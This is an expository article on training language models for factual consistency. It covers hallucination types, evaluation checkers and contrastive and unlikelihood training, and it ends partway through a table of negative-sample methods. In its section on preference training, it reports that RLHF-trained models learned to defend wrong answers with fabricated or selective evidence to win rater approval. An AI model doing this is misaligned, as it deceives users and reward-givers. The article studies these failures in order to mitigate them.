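# Contrastive Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Factual Consistency in Language Models

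## What factual consistency means and why standard training does not secure it

A text is factually consistent when a reference supports every claim in it. The reference can be a document, such as the news article being summarized, or reliable evidence about the world. Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They write fluently on nearly any subject but regularly make statements that the reference contradicts or does not support, which are usually called hallucinations. Early research dealt largely with news summaries, which a reader can compare with the source article. Later work also covers assistants that answer questions, often at length, from what they learned in training. In both settings, ordinary training does little to teach models to distinguish true text from equally fluent false text, and researchers have tried to teach this distinction through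 contrastive learning and reinforcement learning.

### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of error

Faithfulness is factual consistency with a source document that the model receives, while factuality is consistency with the world. A summary can have one without the other. It is unfaithful but factual if it adds a true date missing from the article, and faithful but false if it accurately repeats a mistake in the article.

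Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divided errors by where the wrong content comes from. An intrinsic error misreads the source, combining things that are in it into something it does not support. An extrinsic error adds content that the source does not contain. One of their examples is a BBC article which, much shortened, runs as follows. Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament, has won an online primary and will be his party's candidate for mayor of London. His main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. Boris Johnson is the current mayor. Goldsmith hopes to reach supporters of another party, UKIP. Three summarization systems of the time produced these sentences (the second and third lose their endings here):

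- "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." This is faithful.
- "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate". This is an intrinsic error. Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, but nothing in it says that Khan ever held the office.
- "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". "Nigel" is an extrinsic error, since the name appears nowhere in the article (presumably it comes from Nigel Farage, who led UKIP at the time). The sentence also turns a nomination into an election victory, so a single summary can contain both kinds.

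Extrinsic content is sometimes true. The journalist's own summary of this article dates the election to 2016, but the article doesn't give the year. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they are correct, though they note that the field had no consensus on this. Trained annotators checked the output of four systems on 500 articles and found hallucinations in 73% to 79% of the summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false as well as unsupported, so the question of whether to accept true additions affected few cases. Newer models soon did better. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) counted true additions separately as "world knowledge" and found extrinsic errors in 58.7% of summaries from one pretrained model, BART, and 44.0% from a later one, PEGASUS.

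### What cross-entropy leaves out

Language models learn first by predicting the next token in a very large body of text (pretraining), and then usually by doing the same on selected examples of the task, such as articles paired with summaries (supervised fine-tuning). Both stages use the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a reference text y₁, …, y_T it is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

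The loss falls when the model assigns a higher probability to each next token in the reference text. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, the other tokens lose probability as a group, but the loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among them. Suppose the reference reads "Goldsmith won the nomination" and the model gives "nomination" a probability of 0.6. The loss at that position is −log 0.6 whether the other 0.4 goes to "primary", which is also correct, or to "mayoralty", which is false.

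Cao and Wang note that likelihood training does not guarantee that a model can tell references from incorrect text. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) observed this problem in *ORPO* when they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, only on the preferred replies in a dialogue dataset. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies rose together, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than the preferred ones. Rejected replies in that dataset are not necessarily false, so the experiment applies to factual errors only by analogy, but the analogy is close because a false summary may differ from a true one by a single name.

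Cleaner data would not remove the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text carries no true or false labels and offers only positive examples. The accompanying paper turns this into a theorem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assume training data with no errors at all and divide plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E. They then imagine a quiz that is half valid texts and half random errors, and use the language model to take it, counting a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of the quiz that this procedure gets wrong, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

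err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

For a question about a birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny, because 364 dates are wrong and only two answers are valid, the right date and "I don't know". The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their true frequency. Cross-entropy training pushes δ toward zero, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss. So a model that misjudges 10% of the quiz should generate errors about 20% of the time. For facts that follow no pattern, the paper derives a rough lower bound on errors from the data alone. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

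The bound applies to models that fit their training distribution well. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but has a poor cross-entropy loss. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in principle, but only by departing from the pretraining objective.

### References that are themselves unsupported

Fine-tuning on human-written summaries can make a model less factually consistent if the summaries contain unsupported details, as most do in the widely used XSum dataset. XSum contains about 227,000 BBC articles, with the introductory sentence of each used as the summary and the rest as the source. Journalists put first names, dates and places in that opening sentence and often do not repeat them. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check 500 of these reference summaries, and only 23.1% were faithful to the article. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) cite this result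 as "only 20%" in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, and their own raters judged 23.6% of a smaller sample to be fully supported. A model that reproduces such references well has learned to add details that the article does not supply.

Removing the bad references does not help much. Roit and colleagues filtered the XSum training set with an entailment classifier, which estimates whether a reader of the article would conclude that the summary is true, and kept the 60% of examples that passed. Human raters then judged 31.3% of the retrained model's summaries to be supported, compared with 27.3% without filtering, a difference within the margin of error. The classifier was evidently more lenient than the raters, who were told to fail a summary for any slight deviation.

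Supervised fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it previously got right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats this as a kind of forgetting.

### Preference training and confident style

After fine-tuning, developers usually train the language model on judgments of quality. These judgments are collected as preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that outputs a score, called the reward. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. In this role the language model is called the policy, a term for any rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, which here are the possible next tokens.

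A policy trained only to maximize reward can drift into odd text that scores well, so developers usually add a KL penalty (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). For a response y to a prompt x, the penalty is β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from and β sets the strength. If the policy makes a response twice as probable as the starting model did, the penalty is β · log 2, or about 0.69β. The penalty preserves fluency and task skill, but it also preserves any tendency to hallucinate the starting model had, unless the reward counteracts it strongly enough.

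The reward in preference training often works against factual consistency, and the bias starts with human raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reported that raters were less likely to see errors in assertive outputs. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters penalized expressions of uncertainty but did not favor emphatic wording over plain statements. Before RLHF, models used more phrases that weaken a claim than phrases that strengthen it, and after RLHF this pattern reversed. Every reward model tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) favored responses with high stated confidence.

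Newer reward models still favor confident answers over hedged ones. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all the models tested scored wrong answers significantly higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged, and their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer expressed uncertainty. The evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) includes a more worrying result: models trained with RLHF learned to defend incorrect answers with fabricated or selective evidence, which raised human approval but barely changed correctness.

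Preference training can still improve factuality in some areas. Kalai and colleagues credit it with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters can recognize. An error in an obscure date is much harder to catch, and benchmarks that score answers only as right or wrong also encourage models to guess.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code. This reward does not depend on whether the statements in the chain of thought are factually correct.

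Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on long answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of open-ended questions. An automatic checker split every response into claims and searched the web for supporting evidence. The figures are factual precision, the percentage of claims that the evidence supports.

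| Test set | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen-2.5-32B | QwQ-32B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 75.0 | 65.3 | 73.6 | 56.7 |
| FAVA | 63.0 | 50.8 | 57.8 | 44.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 66.9 | 55.5 | 65.7 | 53.1 |
| Biography | 39.8 | 31.8 | 26.5 | 15.5 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.3 | 14.8 | 22.6 | 13.9 |
| FactBench-Hard | 62.9 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 46.1 |
| Average | 55.0 | 44.7 | 51.4 | 38.3 |

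The reasoning models hallucinated more on every set, by about 10 and 13 points on average. QwQ-32B also gave more detail, with 27.3 supported claims per response against 21.9, but DeepSeek-R1 gave less, with 27.0 against 30.7. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that training aimed at mathematics and code did not address factual accuracy.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found a change in the same direction in twelve models on three other benchmarks, and they attribute it to rewards that depend only on the final answer. When correct answers are rare, nearly all attempts receive zero reward and give the policy nothing to learn from. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets no gradient, so training doesn't move it off that answer. These rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because several of the models that got worse had been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning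 and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

On short factual questions, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 outperformed DeepSeek-V3 in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), scoring 28.5% to 23.8% on SimpleQA and 79.0% to 76.8% on TriviaQA. All four models trained with both fine-tuning on reasoning examples and reinforcement learning improved on both sets. Models trained with only one of these stages mostly got worse, sometimes drastically. MiMo-7B fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning alone. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, described it as still disputed whether models trained with both stages are more prone to hallucination.

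An average can also hide changes in both directions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, tested Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with thinking mode off and then on. Thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.74% of the questions and overturned a right one on 7.50%. They argue that in mathematics a chain of steps can derive the answer from what the question states, whereas thinking longer about a half-remembered fact produces no new evidence and can introduce false associations.

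The gap looks much smaller in more recent models, at least when the same model is tested with reasoning on and off. On *HalluWorld* (2026), a controlled benchmark that checks answers against a defined reference world, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time without reasoning and 5.0% at its medium setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to about 8%, with most of the increase in questions about causes. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, still found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others, but a larger reasoning budget did not raise them. The double-digit gap probably reflects particular models of early 2025 and how their developers trained them, since longer thinking does not seem to produce it by itself.

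### Supplying the missing signal

Three families of methods make training depend on whether a text is correct. Contrastive learning trains the model to distinguish correct texts from negative samples, which contain factual errors. Preference training, when response pairs are ranked by factuality, raises the probability of the more factual response relative to the other. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses for factual consistency and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. All three need a way to decide which texts are wrong, and human annotators are too slow and expensive to judge every response in a training run.

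## Scoring a text for factual consistency

A checker automatically scores a text for factual consistency, in place of human annotators. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 per model-written biography to check it against Wikipedia. Checkers differ most in where their evidence comes from. Those that measure faithfulness already have the source document, while those that measure factuality must first find evidence.

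### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" class). To check a summary, the developer supplies the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and counts only entailment as a pass. Extrinsic errors are often classified as neutral because the source doesn't mention the added content.

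These classifiers learn from large public collections of sentence pairs, and at first they did badly on whole documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite an early test in which an off-the-shelf classifier told consistent summaries from inconsistent ones with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. They blamed the difference in length between training pairs and real documents. In their example, nothing in a four-sentence document supports the last sentence of a three-sentence summary, yet the classifier gave a 0.91 probability of entailment when it read both texts whole. Comparing each document sentence with each summary sentence exposed the error:

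| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The summary's score is the average of the bottom row, 0.67. Without the third sentence it would be 0.985. A second version of SummaC learns to weigh all the scores in a column, because a single spuriously high score can otherwise make an inconsistent sentence look consistent. This version reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on six datasets, five points above earlier methods. Comparing single sentences can also fail when a summary sentence correctly combines facts from two parts of an article, because there may be no single article sentence that entails it.

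Larger classifiers can process a whole article at once. Roit and colleagues used one built on the T5-XXL language model, which outputs "1" if the article entails the summary and "0" if not. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability of "1", which penalizes clear failures heavily. A summary with an entailment probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1, while one with 0.01 scores about −4.6. The policy receives this reward only at the final token because the classifier is designed to score complete texts.

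The method needs no human-written summary, so it suits reinforcement learning on any collection of source documents. The same classifier can filter fine-tuning data or confirm that a negative sample is inconsistent with its source. It cannot verify true information that is absent from the source, because the source is its only evidence.

### Question-answering checks

A question-answering check tests whether the source and the output give the same answers to questions about the output. One model picks out names and noun phrases in the output and writes a question for each, with that name or phrase as the answer. A second model answers the questions from the source, and the checker compares its answers with the original names and phrases. The second model must be able to return "unanswerable", since a question about invented content should have no answer in the source.

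Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, ask questions in both directions. For a document D and a summary S, precision uses the questions Q(S) written from the summary, each with its answer r:

Precision = (1/|Q(S)|) · Σ overlap(answer from D, r).

Recall uses questions written from the document. Each has a weight W, a learned estimate of how likely a human summary is to answer it:

Recall = Σ W · [1 − p(unanswerable from S)] / Σ W.

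The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall measures only whether the summary gives an answer, so a wrong answer still counts toward recall and lowers only precision. On a set of news summaries, precision alone had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings of consistency, compared with 0.42 for the combined score. For relevance, the combined score had the higher correlation, at 0.39 compared with 0.22. Training on the combined score therefore gives a weaker signal about errors but somewhat discourages the model from leaving out content.

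Word overlap is a crude way to compare answers, since "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" share no words and score zero. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021), which checks dialogue against a passage of background knowledge, uses an entailment classifier instead. If the response says that a band was formed in "LA" and the passage says "Los Angeles", the classifier reads each answer together with the question and decides whether one entails the other. Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and neutral cases get their word-overlap score. A question with no answer in the passage also scores 0. Q² discards a question if the answering model, given the response itself, does not return the original phrase. It also discards questions about "I" or "you", since opinions and small talk have no source. If no questions remain, it runs the classifier on the whole response.

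Q² checks facts indirectly. In one example, a response says that "coffee is very acidic", while the passage says "slightly". The first model generates the question "What is very acidic?" from the word "coffee", and Q² finds the error only if the second model returns no answer from the passage. If the second model overlooks "very" and returns "coffee", the answers match and Q² misses the error. Even so, Q² classified 77.3% of responses correctly, compared with 65.3% for the entailment classifier on its own.

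*TRUE* (2022) compared 12 metrics on 11 datasets. Large entailment classifiers and question-answering checks performed best, and combining them worked better still, so they evidently miss different errors. All the methods did poorly on long inputs and personal statements.

A question-answering check is slow to use as a reward because it runs several models on each text. Laban and colleagues mention earlier work that merged the question writer and the answerer into one model to make reinforcement learning more efficient. The check also works well as a separate measure alongside the reward. Roit and colleagues trained with an entailment reward and reported the question-answering metric Q² separately, which helps to show whether a policy has merely learned to score well on its entailment classifier. Researchers still use question-answering checks to evaluate summaries, as in *QFS-Composer* (2026).

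### Extracting and verifying claims

When an assistant answers from memory, there is no source document to check the answer against, and a long answer usually mixes true and false statements. Min and colleagues found that even single sentences from ChatGPT contained both 40% of the time. Their metric, FActScore, splits a response into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then retrieves passages about each fact and uses a language model to judge whether the fact is true. The score is the share of facts that the passages support. This method assumes that support is never debatable, that every fact matters equally and that the evidence does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version.

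SAFE (2024) extended the approach to other subjects and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) then changed what counts as a claim.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | Every statement | Every statement, minus those a model judges irrelevant | Only verifiable events and states |
| Vague references ("his films") | Left as they are | A model rewrites each claim afterwards | The extractor reads neighboring sentences and resolves them |
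| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results per claim |
| Score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

Pronouns cause few problems in FActScore, because every claim is about the person in one known article, but a search engine cannot tell who "his" refers to in "His notable film credits include The Game". SAFE's rewriting step solves this but requires an extra model call for each claim. Its relevance step removed 11% of the claims in five test texts, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE also kept statements such as "3.2 is a number", which raise a score without adding useful information. Human raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. VeriScore finds about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in creative stories, so it does not penalize a model for writing fiction.

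VeriScore labels a claim as unsupported if the search results either contradict it or fail to settle it. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they judged 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and only 3% contradicted. For example, the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era was unsupported because Song and colleagues found no evidence either way. Rewards based on VeriScore therefore favor statements that are easy to look up.

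Splitting a response into smaller claims also loses the links between facts. The response said that winning a karate championship in 1968 solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Search results may confirm that he won and that he was famous as a martial artist, but checking those two claims doesn't test whether the win solidified his reputation.

### Precision, recall at K and F1@K

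Let T be the number of claims in a response and S the number that the evidence supports. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the standard definitions:

- Factual precision: P = S/T
- Recall at K: R_K = min(1, S/K)
- F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall. Evaluators need it because nobody can list every fact a good answer might contain. They usually set it to the median number of claims per response across all the models tested. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, instead uses the median number of supported claims.

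Suppose that one response makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and another makes 40, of which 28 are supported. With K = 20:

| Response | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 supported | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 2 · 0.90 · 0.45 / 1.35 = 0.60 |
| 28 of 40 supported | 28/40 = 0.70 | min(1, 28/20) = 1 | 2 · 0.70 · 1 / 1.70 = 0.82 |

The short response scores higher on precision, and the long one scores higher on F1@20, even though the long one has twelve unsupported claims and the short one has only one. A policy that maximizes precision can simply say less, whereas one that maximizes F1@K can raise its score by adding supported claims until it has K of them. After that, only higher precision can raise its score.

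The ranking also depends on K. For a response with fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), so the short response scores 18/(10 + K). The short response scores higher than the long one whenever K is 11 or less. Song and colleagues used K = 11 for everyday chatbot conversations and K = 32 for LongFact, so the short response would rank higher with the first setting and the long one with the second. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models used to set K could change F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same responses.

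Recall at K counts facts regardless of their importance, so it only roughly measures coverage. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. At K = 20, twenty supported claims about her childhood would earn full recall, and so would twenty about something else entirely.

Claim scores suit preference training because they can rank several responses to one prompt. FLAME, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, ranks responses by precision. Another, FactAlign, labels a response as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average. Reinforcement learning can use the same claim counts as a graded reward.

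### Searching a whole answer for contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) score the whole response at once, without extracting claims. Before training, they search the web for each prompt, using a known good answer as the query, and store up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search picks the eight stored passages that best match the policy's response. The language model Qwen3-32B then reads the prompt, the response and the passages together. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

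The paper describes a correct response as one whose content the evidence fully supports, but the reward penalizes only contradictions. An invented detail that no passage mentions doesn't lower the score, whereas VeriScore would mark it as unsupported. The reward also ignores the number of errors. If the passages contradict the unsupported claims in the two responses above, both score 0, although one has a single error and the other has twelve. If the passages don't address those claims, both score 1.

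A score this coarse is little use for ranking responses into preference pairs, but it suits reinforcement learning, which can compare many attempts at the same prompt. The score applies equally to one-line and long answers. A response of "I don't know" earns full reward because it contradicts nothing.

### General LLM judges

A developer can also ask a capable language model to grade the response directly. Chen, Asai and colleagues used such a judge as a baseline reward and had it rate overall quality from 0 to 10. This method needs only a prompt and can assess qualities that claim counts don't measure, such as whether the answer addresses the question.

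Without evidence, though, a judge can check a claim only against its own memory. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT "True or False?" about each fact in InstructGPT's biographies. Its answers gave the biographies a score of 82%, compared with 42.5% from human checkers. With retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the score fell to 47.6%. Those models date from 2023, but Chen and colleagues argue in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that even the best models of 2025 could not reliably assess a long answer, because they hallucinate too. Their reward therefore uses a judge for relevance and general quality, and uses VeriScore for factual precision.

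Judges do much better when the source document is in the prompt. GPT-5.2 scored a macro-F1 of 86.1 on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 faithfulness tests. Macro-F1 averages performance on consistent and inconsistent texts. Such a judge can label training data well, but calling a frontier model for every response in a reinforcement learning run is expensive.

### Trained hallucination detectors

Detectors are smaller models trained for this one task. Early ones learned from correct summaries to which a program had added errors by fixed rules, for example by negating a sentence. Such errors soon become easy for a detector to spot, and human labels are scarce. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a detector against a generator that learns to fool it. Both start from the same base model.

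The generator receives a question and a document and writes an answer that is meant to contain a hallucination. The detector examines the answer ten times. If it catches the error in three of the ten attempts, the generator's reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it never catches the error, the reward is 0. This rule trains the generator to write errors that are hard but possible to find. The detector then trains on these answers, mixed with faithful ones, and receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The cycle repeats with the improved detector.

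The generator could earn a reward by writing a true answer, which the detector would correctly not flag. To prevent this, the method rewards an answer only if it lacks the known correct answer or names something found in neither the question nor the document. It also deducts a point for refusals and empty replies. When Yang and colleagues removed the first rule, none of the ten generated answers they inspected contained a hallucination, compared with nine in ten under the full method.

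After three rounds of self-play, a detector with 7 billion parameters scored 74.3 (F1) on RAGTruth, a set of human-annotated responses, compared with 74.5 for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. A similar detector, first fine-tuned on RAGTruth's human labels, scored 80.5 after one round, so human annotation is still useful. On LLM-AggreFact, a 4-billion-parameter version scored 84.4 after two rounds, level with DeepSeek-V3.2 but below the 86.4 of FaithLens, a detector trained partly on a larger model's explanations.

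The detector checks a response against a document, so it cannot assess an answer given from memory unless something else retrieves the evidence. It marks the exact words it classifies as unsupported, so a training method could penalize only those words. The detector is also small enough to run throughout reinforcement learning.

### The cost of checking

Which checkers a training method can use depends on their speed and price. An entailment classifier needs one pass through one model. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) count about 60 calls for VeriScore to check a typical response of 14 sentences: 14 to extract claims, 23 to search and 23 to verify. They measured about 100 seconds per response, and Chen and colleagues put the original program at two minutes. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 to grade 400 responses with commercial models, about $2.60 each, before they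 fine-tuned open models to do the work.

A slow checker is tolerable when all the responses exist before training begins. To build preference pairs, Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of about 4,000 prompts. Checking those 40,000 responses one after another at two minutes each would take 56 days, but a developer can split the work among many machines and has to do it only once. In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses at every step and cannot update until they are scored.

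Chen and colleagues brought the time below five seconds by parallelizing the work within each stage of VeriScore. Their version extracts claims from all sentences at once, sends the searches without waiting for each to return, and verifies all the claims together. It requires a pool of servers running Llama-3.3-70B, a model many times larger than most of the detectors above.

VeriFastScore, by Rajendhran and colleagues, searches for evidence once per sentence instead of once per claim. It then gives the response and about 4,000 tokens of evidence to one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which lists and labels every claim in a single pass. VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and its scores for individual responses correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. Fine-tuning was essential, since GPT-4o, given only a few examples in its prompt, missed 71% of the claims.

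The single-pass search for contradictions can score two to four times as many responses as a VeriScore reward on the same hardware, and it needs no web searches during training because it uses stored pages. But those pages come from a search for the known good answer. If the policy makes a false claim about a side topic, the stored pages may contain nothing that contradicts it, and the response still earns full reward.

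## Contrastive training against summaries with errors

Much of the early work on faithful summarization trained models on correct summaries and on copies with errors added deliberately. Because researchers added the errors themselves, they knew which summaries were false without running a checker. Some lowered the probability of the false text directly, while others moved the model's internal representations of true and false summaries further apart.

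### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss for tokens that the model should not produce. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, designed it to stop repetition. When their model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences it produced were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. For a set C of unwanted tokens at position t, the loss is

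L_UL = − Σ log(1 − p(c | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)), summed over every c in C.

An unwanted token with a probability of 0.6 adds −log 0.4, or about 0.92, to the loss. This penalty shrinks as the token becomes less likely, to about 0.11 at a probability of 0.1 and only 0.01 at a probability of 0.01. Training also includes the usual cross-entropy loss on the correct text.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That!*, applied the penalty to contradictions in dialogue. Using sentence pairs labelled entailing, neutral or contradictory, they trained a model with cross-entropy on the consistent replies and penalized every token of the contradictory ones. Before this training, contradictions had a perplexity of 12.5 and neutral replies 36.7. Lower perplexity means higher probability, so the model assigned more probability to contradictions. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because a contradiction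 repeats so many words of the sentence it contradicts. After training, perplexity was 248.9 for contradictions and 39.4 for neutral replies, and the model assigned the neutral reply a higher probability in 78% of pairs, up from 18%. Its perplexity on ordinary conversation barely changed (11.4 before, 11.9 after).

One example shows that the model did not simply learn to avoid certain words. When a speaker had said they did not like running, training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 and lowered that of "I despise running" from 29.9 to 9.4. When the speaker had said they liked running, the changes went the other way.

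Summaries with errors are harder to train against because most of their words are correct. If one place name is wrong, penalizing every token also lowers the probability of the correct words around it, while cross-entropy raises it. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, avoid this by penalizing only the wrong words. They collected about 112,000 summaries from four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4o mark the unsupported spans. In one dialogue, Robert asks Pam to text him a shop's address, but the summary says that he provided it. After unlikelihood training, the model wrote that he requested the address.

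Huang and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the cross-entropy loss on the wrong tokens. This loss has no lower limit, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Gradient ascent helped slightly when the negative examples had a weight of 0.01, but larger weights could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still helped at a weight of 0.7. On dialogue summaries, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5. GPT-4o marked the training errors and also gave these scores, so some of the gain may reflect its biases, but the score from AlignScore, a separate checker, also rose from 0.900 to 0.918.

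### CLIFF's contrastive loss

Cao and Wang's CLIFF takes a different route. It represents each summary as a vector and trains the model to place correct summaries close together and incorrect ones further away. For each article there is a set P of positive samples (correct summaries) and a set N of negative samples. Take one positive, i, as the anchor and another positive, j, as its partner. The loss for this pair is

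ℓ(i, j) = − log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(hᵢ, hₖ)/τ) ],

where k runs over every summary in P and N except the anchor. The vectors are h, and sim is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, and CLIFF sets it to 1. The loss is low when the partner is much closer to the anchor than the negative samples are.

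Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor, and two negative samples have similarities of 0.8 and 0.3. The exponentials are about 2.46, 2.23 and 1.35, so

ℓ = −log [2.46 / (2.46 + 2.23 + 1.35)] = −log 0.41 ≈ 0.90.

If training pushes the harder negative from 0.8 down to 0.2, its exponential falls to 1.22 and

ℓ = −log [2.46 / (2.46 + 1.22 + 1.35)] = −log 0.49 ≈ 0.72.

Lowering the easier negative by the same amount instead, from 0.3 to −0.3, would reduce the loss only to 0.79. The loss therefore falls most when the model separates correct summaries from the negatives it currently confuses with them.

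CLIFF computes a summary's vector by averaging the outputs of the model's last layer over all the summary's tokens and passing the result through a small extra network. Cao and Wang also tried using only the tokens in names, or only the last token. Averaging over all tokens worked best overall, although the differences were at most a few tenths of a point on QuestEval, the question-answering check. Without the extra network, the models produced more repetitive and nonsensical text.

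The loss needs at least two positives per article, but news datasets usually have only one reference summary. Cao and Wang made a second by translating the reference into German and back, which rewords it while mostly keeping the meaning. They discarded translations that introduced a new name or altered a quotation. This left 182,114 translations for the roughly 204,000 training articles in XSum. For CNN/Daily Mail, a news dataset with longer summaries that stay closer to the article's wording, it left 91,468 for about 287,000 articles.

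The full training loss is the sum

L = L_CE + λ · L_CL,

where L_CE is cross-entropy, L_CL is the contrastive loss over the whole training set, and λ is 1. The cross-entropy term is still needed because the contrastive term says nothing about which word should come next.

### Making summaries with errors

To find out which errors to imitate, Cao and Wang had two annotators mark mistakes in 600 summaries, 150 from each of BART and PEGASUS on each of the two datasets. Agreement was modest, with Fleiss's kappa at 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/Daily Mail (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Extrinsic errors were more common on both datasets, and over 55% of the intrinsic errors involved a name. The models also tended to assign low probabilities when they invented something. In a summary about the footballer Wayne Rooney, BART gave the first token of "Manchester City", which was wrong, a probability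 of 0.10, but gave "Wayne", which was correct but missing from the article, a probability of 0.92.

They then tried several ways of producing negative samples. Their running example is a reference summary about a "rare" short-eared owl that was found emaciated in Flintshire and is now recovering.

| Method | How it works | Result for the owl |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replace a name with another of the same type from the article | Found in Bettisfield |
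| Mask-and-fill, names | Blank out a name and let BART fill the gap without seeing the article | Found in a field in South Yorkshire |
| Mask-and-fill, relations | Blank out two related phrases and let BART fill both | Found dead in London |
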